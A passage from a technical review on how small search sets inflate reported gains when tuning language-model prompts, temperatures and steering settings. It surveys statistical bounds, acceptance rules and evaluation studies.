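They checked the formula in runs where they had also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions. For the candidate that scored best on a small set, they compared its lead over its round's average on that set with its lead on the held-out questions. With 16 questions in the small set, the held-out lead was between 1% and 51% of the small-set lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's prediction of this fraction was off by 0.064 on average when they assumed normally distributed true gains, and by 0.034 when they used the actual distribution, which included a few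 disastrous rewrites. Those rewrites inflate s without helping to tell the good candidates apart, so the normal version gives the scores too much weight.

### A guarantee for the worst case

A team might want a limit that its scores will almost never exceed, whatever the configurations are like. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use a standard inequality for this. For one configuration fixed in advance and scored on n problems, the chance that its score is off by τ or more is at most 2e^(−2τ²n), where e is here the constant 2.718. For k configurations, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most k times as large, an argument known as the union bound. Setting 2k·e^(−2τ²n) equal to a tolerated failure rate δ and solving for τ gives

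τ = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With k = 20, n = 30 and δ = 0.05, the limit is √(6.68/60), or about 33 points. In at least 95% of searches, none of the 20 scores will be off by more than that. Lowering the limit to 5 points would take about 1,340 problems.

The limit is nearly twice the 17 points expected with independent errors and more than four times the 7.6 expected with similar configurations. It exceeds 17 partly because 17 is an average, while the guarantee has to hold in 95% of searches. With independent normal errors, the largest of 20 errors exceeds about 25.5 points in 5% of searches. Covering scores that are too low as well as too high raises this to about 27.5. The remaining 6 points arise because the inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1 and is looser than the normal curve. The limit is also the same however similar the configurations are, because the union bound adds their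 chances of failure as if no two ever failed on the same search set.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Models from two large automated searches were also very similar to each other. When one classifier's score is close to its true accuracy, a similar classifier's score probably is too, so each extra classifier adds less risk of a misleading score. With 50,000 test images, the ordinary bound allows about 257,000 classifiers with every score within 1 point of true accuracy, and their improved bound allows about four times as many. This gain hardly matters on a small search set, because the number of configurations enters the formula only through a logarithm. Counting the 20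 configurations as 5 would lower the limit from 33 points to 30.

Viakhirev and colleagues instead derived limits on the average error that hold for noise of any shape, as long as its variance is known. For 20 independent scores with a standard error of 9.1 points each, the largest error averages at most 28 points, compared with 17 for normal noise. If the errors tend to rise and fall together, as they do on a shared search set, the limit rises to 39 points. In their simulations, the actual value was typically about 75% of the limit when configurations were scored on separate questions and 37% when they were scored on the same ones. The average error reaches the limit for independent scores only when some scores are many times noisier than others, and none of their real sets came close to that.

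### Searches that react to their own scores

The union bound requires the team to fix all 20 configurations before seeing any scores. A grid of five temperatures and four prompts meets this condition. An adaptive search, in which an optimizer uses earlier scores to choose what to try next or a person notices that low temperatures did well and tries more of them, does not. The guarantee must then cover every configuration the search might have tried, not only those it did try. A score on 30 problems can take 31 values, so a 20-step search that always reacts to the same scores in the same way could follow up to 31¹⁹ different paths. Replacing 20 with that number in the formula gives a limit of about 107 points, which is useless because no score can be off by more than 100.

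*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) expresses the same problem as the number of examples needed for m scores to all be accurate to within τ. If the configurations are fixed in advance, this number grows with log m / τ². If each choice depends on earlier scores and the search sees plain averages, it can grow in proportion to m. Adding random noise to each score before the search sees it reduces this to roughly √m, because the search learns less about the particular examples. If the search works in r rounds and chooses each round's configurations before seeing any of that round's scores, about r times the non-adaptive number can be enough. A search that tries 20 configurations in two batches of ten is therefore much closer to a grid search, in the number of examples it needs, than one that tries them one at a time.

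An experiment in Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper shows how much adaptive reuse of a holdout set can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, where the standard error was only half a point, because it added up many small chance correlations. A prompt optimizer that adds an instruction for each problem it has just failed could overfit in a similar way, although most searches over a few numeric settings have far less opportunity to do so.

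Replacing the current configuration whenever a new one scores higher causes a winner's curse even when the search tries only one change at a time. Suppose a change makes the system 5.8 points worse, and the measured gain has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, as it does when two configurations get different results on about 10% of 30 problems. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear to be 3 points better on average. If a search drew fresh problems at every step and nearly all its proposals were slightly harmful, its true accuracy would drift downwards while each accepted change appeared to be a gain.

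Most searches reuse the same problems, so a configuration that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and every later configuration has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

Suppose the current configuration scored 60% but has a true accuracy of 53%, a challenger has a true accuracy of 56%, and each has an individual error of 4.1 points. The challenger would win about 70% of the time on fresh problems, but only about 16% of the time on the reused problems, where it must score above 60%. The lucky score also blocks bad changes. A challenger with a true accuracy of 50% would win 30% of the time on fresh problems, but less than 1% of the time on the reused ones. The lucky score is less of a barrier to a small rewrite of the current prompt, which may benefit from much of the same luck.

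Hu and Tang found some signs of lock-in in runs where a small model rewrote a prompt over many rounds, with four candidates per round and a reused set of 16 questions. For changes accepted in the first round, before any selection had taken place, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points on average, close to the predicted 9.0. For changes accepted later, against a prompt that had already won on the same questions, the excess was 5.2 points, while the prediction for fresh questions was 9.7. With 64 questions, the later excess was 1.9 points and the prediction was 3.7. Lock-in would produce such a gap between the observed and predicted figures.

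Hu and Tang acknowledge that they did not isolate the mechanism causally. It is also unclear whether lock-in makes a search miss real improvements. In separate runs that scored every candidate on held-out questions, 14% of the candidates in later rounds appeared to beat the current prompt by up to 1.8 points, and the search accepted almost none of them. But 1.8 points is within one standard error of the held-out measurement, so these candidates may have been no better. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new questions every round, which removes lock-in, the final gain was no higher.

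## How search-set size and search budget change the result

The example team has 600 attempts to spend. It can use them to try more configurations, score each configuration on more problems, or repeat runs on the same problems. Each use affects the winning configuration's true accuracy and how far its reported score exceeds that accuracy.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Trying more configurations means scoring each one on fewer problems. Suppose again that the true accuracies have a spread of 3 points and that any two configurations differ on 10% of problems. The selection model from the previous section then gives these results for 600 attempts:

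| Configurations × problems | Winner's true lead over the average | Overstatement of that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 10 | 2.7 points | 15.1 points |
| 20 × 30 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 × 60 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 6 × 100 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 × 300 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

With a fixed search budget, going from 60 configurations to 6 leaves more problems for testing each one. This reduces the overstatement from 15 points to under 2, while the winner's true quality varies by about half a point over that range. Trying more configurations helps more when they differ more in quality. With a true spread of 10 points, testing 60 configurations on 10 problems gives a true lead of 18.9 points, compared with 17.3 for 20 configurations on 30 problems. A team should therefore try more configurations if it has little idea which settings matter, and use more problems if it is choosing between neighbouring temperatures.

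As long as unused problems remain, spending an attempt on a new problem reduces the variance of a configuration's score at least as much as repeating an old one. If each configuration gets N attempts, with r attempts per problem, the variance is (W + rB)/N, where W comes from randomness in the answers and B from differences between problems, so it grows with r when N is fixed. Under Miller's assumption that success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is 9.1 points for 30 attempts on 30 problems and 11.8 points for 30 attempts on 10 problems. Repeats make sense once the problems run out, which happens quickly with AIME.

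Few studies have directly tested how to split a search budget between candidates and problems, and those are small. Hu and Tang divided 256 evaluations per round between candidate prompts and problems on a question-sorting task. The final gains were 16.7 points with one candidate, 13.9 with two, 24.2 with eight and 14.6 with sixteen. Each split had only two runs, and the differences are within the variation between runs.

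*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) describes an optimizer that picks the number of problems per prompt to reach a target standard error, up to a limit of 30. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles, it scored 74.3% on test questions with its default target, 65.0% with a stricter target of 5 points, and 61.5% with a looser target of 15 points. Even with the default target, search scores only weakly predicted held-out scores. Among the highest-scoring prompts of each search, the median correlation between the two was 0.20, and the chosen prompt beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points.

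*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) searched over scaffolds, scoring each candidate on only part of a 130-task validation set. Scores on 20% of the tasks had a rank correlation of 0.62 with scores on all 130, compared with 0.13 for scores on 7% (about nine tasks). The winner of the 20% search ranked 12th of 60 candidates on the full set, scoring 51.3% against 54.7% for the best candidate. The winner of the 7% search ranked 10th, probably by luck given the correlation of 0.13. Each figure comes from a single search.

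### A pre-registered test of search-set size

Hu and Tang ran the most careful test of search-set size, and recorded their hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They started a small Qwen2.5 model with a one-sentence instruction and used the same search set of 16, 64 or 256 problems throughout each run. In each of 20 rounds, they gave the model four problems it had failed, and it wrote four new versions of the instruction. They scored all four on the search set and replaced the current instruction with the best one if it scored higher, a rule called greedy acceptance.

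The failed problems came from a separate pool, so the size of the search set affected only the scoring. Hu and Tang measured final performance on another 600 problems that the loop never used. They repeated each condition with eight random seeds. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer needed, and in Banking77 it sorts customer messages into 77 intents. GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, is the only reasoning task of the three.

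| Task and model size | Real gain with 16 / 64 / 256 problems | Final search score minus held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 points | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 points |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

The final search score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with a search set of 16 problems, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The gain in held-out accuracy rose with search-set size only on TREC. On GSM8K, the difference in gain between 256 and 16 problems was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the data do not show a benefit from the larger set.

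The likely reason is that there were few good changes to find on GSM8K. In a pilot run, the model's first rewrites of the GSM8K instruction were on average 7.7 points worse than the original, whereas its first rewrites on TREC were usually better. A larger search set helps a loop recognise good changes but doesn't help it generate them. Even with 256 problems, nearly half of the changes that the GSM8K loops accepted lowered held-out accuracy. A loop with 256 problems also makes 16 times as many evaluations as one with 16, so the TREC gains do not show that a team on a fixed budget should prefer more problems.

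Most teams start from a prompt that already works reasonably well, so Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and an instruction from one of its earlier runs. With 16 problems, the loop's reported gain on TREC averaged 14.8 points over eight seeds, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain averaged 11.7 points and held-out accuracy rose by 0.2. With 256 problems, the reported gains were 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

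### Two prompt optimizers

GEPA and MIPROv2 are widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA shows a model a few failures from a training set, asks it to diagnose them and rewrite the prompt, and scores promising rewrites on a validation set. It keeps a pool of prompts to build on and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions at the start, then uses a statistical model of earlier scores to decide which to try next. Both optimizers use the validation set as the search set.

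Hu and Tang used Qwen3.5-4B to answer the problems and a larger Qwen model to write the prompts. They gave GEPA 1,000 evaluations, each scoring one answer. With 16 search problems, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the prompt was really 0.9 points worse. Qwen3.5-4B already solved 95% of the GSM8K problems, so there was almost no room for improvement. With 256 search problems, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

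Yet the larger set did not make GEPA's final prompt better. At 2,250 evaluations, the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 search problems, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. On Banking77, the gains were 3.7, 1.3 and 0.8. With 16 problems, scoring a prompt on the full set used so few evaluations that GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts, compared with 9 when it had 256 problems. The extra exploration roughly made up for the noisier choice of prompt, as the table of splits would suggest.

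MIPROv2 drew almost the same 16 instructions whatever the size of the search set and ran 24 trials, each on the whole set. On TREC, the real gain was 11.4 points with 256 problems and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set did better in all five seeds. Here the extra problems only improved the measurement, but the search used 16 times as many evaluations. In some 16-problem runs, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first.

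A longer search on the same problems raised GEPA's reported gain by more than its real gain. With 64 search problems, going from 1,000 to 4,000 evaluations raised the reported gain on TREC from 24.4 to 28.8 points and the real gain from 19.3 to 21.6. On Banking77, the reported gain rose from 7.5 to 13.4 points and the real gain from 2.4 to 2.9.

A simple optimizer can sometimes match a more elaborate one with fewer model calls. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a loop that shows a model a few random solved examples, asks it for a prompt, scores the prompt on a fixed subset of the validation problems and keeps the best. Each round uses one call to write the prompt and one call per problem, so the 320-call search on AIME 2025 tried 20 prompts on 15 problems each. Across six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, the loop matched GEPA's average accuracy using 1,761 calls per task, compared with GEPA's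 3,936. GEPA remained ahead on LiveBench-Math, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B. This is some evidence that better proposals justify the extra calls on reasoning tasks, though the GPT-4.1 mini average comes from a single seed.

### Small searches checked on larger sets

A small search set can fail to distinguish a configuration that beats the baseline on held-out data from one that does worse. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used a search to tune the prompts of three language-model agents that debate whether a text supports a claim. Two of the resulting configurations each solved 16 of the 24 search examples, one more than the baseline. On 120 held-out examples, one scored 59.17% and the other 50.83%, a gap of 8.34 points, while the baseline scored 53.33%. The held-out gap is uncertain, because repeated runs of the baseline on 120 examples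 varied by about 3.3 points.

Mitra and Mahmud tuned prompts for two models on five benchmarks, mostly with 14 to 32 validation problems per search. Across the 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation problems and 5.2 on test problems. Of the 12 searches that improved the validation score, nine also improved the test score, and the other three each reduced the number of correct test answers by one. The 7.9-point gain does not isolate the effect of selection, because the validation problems also served as feedback and some searches returned the last prompt instead of the best one.

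Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to tune an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Other language models scored the reports from 0 to 1. The search set had 24 tasks, and the held-out set had 500 tasks on topics that did not appear in the search. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the search set and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the held-out set, so the gain shrank from 0.202 to 0.079. Of that 0.123 difference, 0.093 came from the tuned prompt's inflated search score and 0.030 from the baseline's unluckily low one.

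Two more seeds gave search gains of 0.290 and 0.147, with held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112. All three held-out gains were clearly above zero, so tuning on 24 tasks worked, but the search overstated the gains by very different amounts. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were answers copied from the training tasks. Lumer and colleagues tested whether the copied answers explained the gap between search and held-out gains by running the prompt on the questions whose answers it contained. The gain was only 0.090, close to the held-out figure, and they conclude that selection on few tasks with noisy scoring is the better explanation.

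Gains from a search can also carry over well on reasoning problems. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a combined validation score on MATH-500 from 0.7745 to 0.8250 and held-out accuracy by 7.6 points. SkillOpt, a second optimizer that edits a document of instructions, raised search accuracy from 72% to 78% and held-out accuracy by 3.6 points. On HotpotQA, however, the one edit SkillOpt accepted out of 20 raised the search score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points.

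### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance lets in lucky changes, a natural remedy is to demand more evidence. Hu and Tang compared several such rules.

The McNemar test computes the probability that two equally good configurations would split the discordant problems at least as unevenly in the winner's favor as the observed split. For the example winner's six-to-three split, that probability is about one quarter, so the change fails a test at the 5% level. It would need to win eight of the nine discordant problems to pass.

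Select-then-confirm splits the search set in half, picks the best candidate on one half, and accepts it only if it also beats the current configuration on the other half.

The Bayes gate uses a pilot run to estimate how good proposed changes usually are. If the candidates' errors are independent, it accepts a change only when the measured gain exceeds

−μ × e²/s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, s is the spread of those effects and e is the standard error of the measured gain. Suppose changes make the system 2 points worse on average, with a spread of 3 points, and e is 5.8 points. The threshold is then about 7.4 points, so the gate would reject a gain of two problems out of 30 and accept a gain of three. The less the proposals differ and the noisier the scores, the higher the threshold.

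*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats the decision as a betting game. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the discordant problems one by one, staking half its wealth on the new configuration each time. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The test accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the new configuration is no better, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test can therefore stop as soon as there is enough evidence without raising the error rate. Eight wins in a row are enough to accept the change, and each loss takes almost two more wins to offset. The winner in the example search, with six wins and three losses, would end with a wealth of 1.4.

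Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that solved GSM8K problems, with 40 problems for the search and 120 others to audit each decision. In one experiment, he planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it gave a large real gain. PACE accepted only the removal. Greedy acceptance also removed the instruction, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted brought no real improvement. In another experiment, where no real gain was available, greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run and lowered the weakest model's score by 4.9 points, while PACE made almost no changes. PACE missed some of the available gain when the planted flaw was milder, improving the score by 14 points compared with 18 for greedy acceptance.

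Hu and Tang's single-decision tests are consistent with Shawn's results. When each decision used 16 fresh problems, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes gate raised it by 0.28 points, and the McNemar test and PACE left it almost unchanged because they rarely accepted anything.

This advantage disappeared over complete runs with a reused search set. With 16 problems, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (standard error 1.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). The McNemar test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy acceptance on the two TREC settings. Hu and Tang did not test PACE over complete runs. In exploratory runs on TREC with 16 problems, a related betting test accepted no changes, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points.

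One reason is that the strict rules need more evidence than 16 problems can provide. A change that improves accuracy by 10 points adds only one or two correct answers out of 16. On TREC, several changes of this size make up much of the final gain, and a rule that rejects them all stays near the starting prompt. Shawn's planted gain was about 57 to 74 points, which any test would detect. On Banking77, where good changes were rare, rejecting every change was nearly the best policy, and the McNemar test did slightly better than greedy acceptance.

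The other reason may be lock-in, which makes greedy acceptance stricter on its own after the first few changes. The single-decision tests drew fresh problems each time, so they left out this effect. The Bayes gate also depends on its pilot. On GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, the gate ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance.

These results do not rule out a small benefit. Hu and Tang estimate that their pooled comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement, but it could easily have missed a 1-point improvement. Final search scores were also still unreliable under the stricter rules. With 16 problems, the Bayes gate's final search score on GSM8K exceeded held-out accuracy by 22 points.

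### Spending more problems on promising candidates

A search can drop weak configurations early instead of testing every configuration on the same number of problems. Successive halving scores all candidates on a few problems, discards the worse half, doubles the number of problems for the rest and repeats. With the team's 600 attempts, it could score 24 configurations on 10 problems, the best 12 on 20, the best 6 on 40 and the best 3 on 80, if each stage keeps the results from the one before.

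The finalists then have scores on 80 problems instead of 30. The risk is in the first stage, where 10 problems give little information about each configuration. With a true spread of 3 points and 10% disagreement, the truly best of the 24 configurations would be in the discarded half roughly one time in five. The finalists' scores also remain somewhat inflated, because they include the problems used to select them in earlier stages.

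Hyperband reduces the first-stage risk by running successive halving several times, with some runs starting with many candidates on few problems and others with few candidates on many problems. HbBoPs, a prompt-selection method from Schneider and colleagues, combines Hyperband with a statistical model that predicts which prompts are worth trying. They tested it on ten tasks, including GSM8K, with 250 candidate prompts per task and a budget large enough to score only 25 prompts on the full validation set. For GSM8K that is about 33,000 calls, so plain successive halving would start by scoring each of the 250 prompts on about 16 problems.

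On a scale where 0 is the error of the best prompt and 1 is that of the worst, random search scoring every chosen prompt in full ended with a test error of 0.214. The best method that did so reached 0.185, successive halving 0.159 and HbBoPs 0.150. HbBoPs had its largest advantage early. At a quarter of the budget it was about 24% better than successive halving, but by the end the two were nearly equal on test problems.

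The extra search helped much more on the validation problems than on the test problems. As HbBoPs went from a quarter of the budget to the full budget, its normalised error fell from 0.081 to 0.029 on the validation set, almost two thirds, and from 0.190 to 0.150 on the test set, about a fifth. At the full budget, the search was choosing nearly the best prompt for the validation set, so only a larger or different validation set could have brought it much closer to the best prompt for the test set.

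Later methods combine staged evaluation with paired comparison. *HERO* (2026) scores four candidate prompts and the current prompt on the same 50 examples, then allots two more batches of 50 to the candidates that look worth testing further. This takes at most 300 candidate evaluations, compared with 1,000 for scoring all four on the full set of 250. HERO accepts a change if the estimated improvement exceeds 1 point, which is less than the noise. If two prompts disagree on 10% of examples, the standard error of the difference in their scores is still 2.6 points after 150 examples. HERO therefore keeps the accepted prompts and runs a second staged comparison among them at the end. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) builds a fixed pool of prompts, then scores only some of them in full, choosing them at random or with a small model that predicts scores from the prompt's text.

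### How many problems a 3-point gain needs

Staged evaluation saves attempts on weak candidates, but it does not reduce the number of problems needed to show that one configuration beats another. That number follows from the paired-gain variance given earlier, (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the share of discordant problems and Δ is the true gain.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

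n = 7.85 × (q − Δ²)/Δ².

With q = 0.10 and Δ = 0.03, this is about 870 problems, close to the 969 that Miller's formula gave under its own assumptions.

| True gain | Problems needed, 10% discordant | Problems needed, 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 310 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 230 |

The example team measured a gain of 10 points with 30% of problems discordant. Even if the true gain were 10 points, the team would need about 230 problems to confirm it reliably, nearly eight times as many as it has. AIME has 30 problems a year, so collecting 870 would take 29 years of contests. Scoring all 20 configurations on those 870 problems would take 17,400 attempts, or 190 to 290 million tokens at the AIME 2025 lengths given earlier.

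A search can make a useful choice with less evidence than that. If one configuration is truly 3 points better than another and they disagree on 10% of problems, the better one will score higher about 70% of the time on 30 problems and 83% of the time on 100. That is enough for a search to improve a system on average, which is how GEPA could do as well with 16 problems as with 256. Showing that the chosen configuration is 3 points better than the baseline still takes the 870 problems.

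## The argument that tuning a few settings rarely overfits

Prompt optimizers produced most of the inflated scores in Hu and Tang's runs. A team that adjusts only a temperature and a thinking budget may think it has little to fear, and there is a good argument on its side:

1. A few numeric settings yield few configurations that really behave differently. A model at temperature 0.6 is nearly the same system as at 0.7.
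2. All configurations face the same problems, so an easy search set raises every score together and leaves the ranking alone.
3. The real differences between configurations are larger than the remaining noise.
4. New problems come from the same source as the search problems.

Together, these points imply that the winner of the search will also be the best configuration on new problems, or close to it, even if its search score is slightly too high.

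Tuning temperature also leaves little room to memorise answers. A model's weights can memorise thousands of examples, but changing the temperature to fix one problem in a set of 30 changes the model's behaviour on the other 29. Fregonara and colleagues measured this difference on five classification benchmarks. Models trained directly on the test data reached 98.9% to 100% accuracy on it. Models trained normally, with the test data used only to choose four or five training settings, closed at most 9.6% of the gap between their ordinary accuracy and that of the models trained on the test data.

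### Tuning on the test set on purpose

The same study is the best evidence for the whole argument. Fregonara and colleagues used two image benchmarks and three language tasks, with eight models on each. For each model on each task, they ran 30 searches of 30 random configurations, training 36,000 models in total. After each search, they compared the test scores of the configuration chosen on the test set and the one chosen on the validation set.

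Choosing configurations by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy gained about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. In 35 of the 40 pairings of model and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's accuracy between runs. On CIFAR-10 the two rules tied in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same configuration. Fregonara and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on 2,000 newly collected images, where the test-tuned models lost their advantage but did about as well as the validation-tuned ones, averaging 86.12% against 86.16%.

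They then ranked the eight models on each benchmark. When one model had a test-tuned score and its rivals had validation-tuned scores, that model overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. When all eight had test-tuned scores, this happened in only two cases, and each time the model passed a neighbour whose accuracy was within 0.3 points of its own. The top model never changed. Tuning on the test set inflated all the scores by similar amounts, so the inflation mostly cancelled out of the comparison.

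Older studies support the same conclusion. Recht and colleagues found that classifiers ranked in almost the same order on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets as on the originals, which researchers had reused for years. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants repeatedly checked their models against a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle entrants can use their scores to decide what to try next, which random search does not do, so this is a harder test.

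Fregonara and colleagues' comparison with run-to-run variation is weaker than it sounds. Averaging several runs shrinks the random error that the standard deviation describes, but it does not remove the inflation from tuning on the test set, which is always in the same direction. A gain smaller than the standard deviation is hard to notice in a single run, but it can still mislead anyone who compares a test-tuned average with a validation-tuned one.

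Their test sets were also much larger than a typical set of contest problems. RTE, one of the smallest, had about 509 examples. The standard error on 30 problems is about four times as large as on RTE, and if the inflation grew in proportion, the gains of 1.3 to 2.8 points would become 5 to 12.

Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no reasoning tasks and that their confidence intervals are wide, with 30 runs per model. They also note that they used random search, and that a search that learns from earlier scores could overfit more. Agbaria's thesis compared the two kinds of search on small language models. Inflation and overtuning levelled off in the later trials of random search but kept growing under an adaptive method. The thesis covers only two tasks and includes no statistical test of the difference.

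### Temperature and steering on reasoning problems

The claim that a few settings give few different configurations holds up well for temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four open models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. On almost every question, the success rate had a single peak, either at temperature 0 or at some higher value, and fell away from it. They used pass@K, which counts a question as solved if any of K attempts is right. An optimal mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some K, but most of that advantage disappeared when they retuned a single temperature for each K.

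The best temperature also depends little on which questions the team has, because the choice of temperature matters mainly for questions of middling difficulty. Suppose a model gets ten attempts per question, and a better temperature raises its chance of success on each attempt by a fifth. If its success rate on a question rises from 10% to 12% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten rises from 65% to 72%. For a question at 0.1% per attempt, that chance rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%, and for one at 60%, success was already almost certain. With ten attempts, the questions of middling difficulty are those with a success rate of roughly 2% to 27% per attempt.

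Orly and colleagues tested this by randomly changing the weight of easy and hard questions, choosing a temperature on the distorted mix, and scoring it on the original one. About 90% of the choices lost less than 10% under severe distortions, as did 99% under moderate ones.

This is good evidence that a temperature chosen on questions of one difficulty also works on questions of another. It is weaker evidence about small searches, because Orly and colleagues had thousands of answers to each question and the example team has one. Their finding also suggests a problem for the team. If accuracy differs between temperatures only on questions of medium difficulty, a team searching on 30 problems may be choosing its temperature based on only a handful of them.

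Sampling weakens the claim that errors rise and fall together. If a model solves a problem with probability p, two attempts by the same configuration disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This averages one third if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, so running one configuration twice on 30 problems would give different results on about ten of them. In the example, the winner and baseline differed on nine. A trained image classifier gives the same label every time, so test scores like Fregonara and colleagues' don't contain this noise.

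For many reasoning settings, the real differences between values also appear to be smaller than the noise. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers out of 156 at temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and takes this as a sign that some randomness helps, but 0.4 beat 0 by only one answer. Even if all 156 attempts were independent, the standard error of each score would be 3.7 percentage points, more than the 2.6-point gap between the best and worst scores. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 20 answers to each MATH training problem and then checked them. Neither the writing temperature nor the checking temperature made a significant difference.

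Scores can vary even more when the settings control training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) ran a fine-tuning method with 16 random seeds at the same settings, and the average score on four mathematics benchmarks differed by up to a factor of two between seeds. The paper prioritizes models trained at temperature 0.5 because their results vary more and so reach higher peaks. This is a sensible way to find one good model, but it does not show that 0.5 is the better setting for someone training a new model.

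Steering has a cleaner test. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, divided MATH-500 into 160 problems for building steering vectors, 60 for choosing the layer, the strength and other settings, and 280 that they scored once at the end. They tested five steering methods on two models and six on the third. The averages across methods below come from their individual scores:

| Model | No steering | Best steering method | Average of the steering methods |
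|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.4% | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 51.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 51.1% | 50.4% |

The best method gained 0.7 to 3.2 points on the 280 held-out problems, or two to nine extra correct answers. Picking the best method by its held-out score is another selection step. The average method gained 2.2 points on Qwen and almost nothing on the other two models. If steering changed the result on 10% of the problems, the standard error of a gain would be 1.9 points. Sixty problems were enough to find settings that usually did no harm, and the improvement on Qwen was probably real. Cai and colleagues also tried the same settings on two other contests, with uneven results.

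When the real differences between configurations are small, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Suppose 20 configurations have a true spread of only 1 point and any two differ on 10% of the 30 search problems. By the selection model used earlier, the winner would appear to lead the average configuration by 7.9 points but would really lead it by 0.4. The truly best configuration would lead by about 1.9, so the team would lose about 1.5 points by choosing the wrong one. Its system would be no worse for the search, but nearly all of the gain it reported would be illusory. For a search over a few decoding settings, the argument therefore supports the choice of configuration much better than it supports the reported score.

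Some teams avoid tuning on a small search set altogether. *Test-Time Calibration for Parallel Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared 16 temperatures on the MATH training set, then used 0.8 for every experiment, on both MATH-500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The choice balanced accuracy against variety and followed earlier work, so it depended little on any single score.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) reuses a pattern in the best temperatures found on MATH, instead of their exact values, when tuning on a programming benchmark. Its method samples a short statement of intent at one temperature and the full answer at another. On MATH, the best pair always had the higher temperature for the intent, so the search on the programming benchmark covered only such pairs. However, forcing the two temperatures to be equal worked just as well on MATH, which shows that a setting can win every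 search and still make no practical difference.

### Does a lead survive equal tuning?

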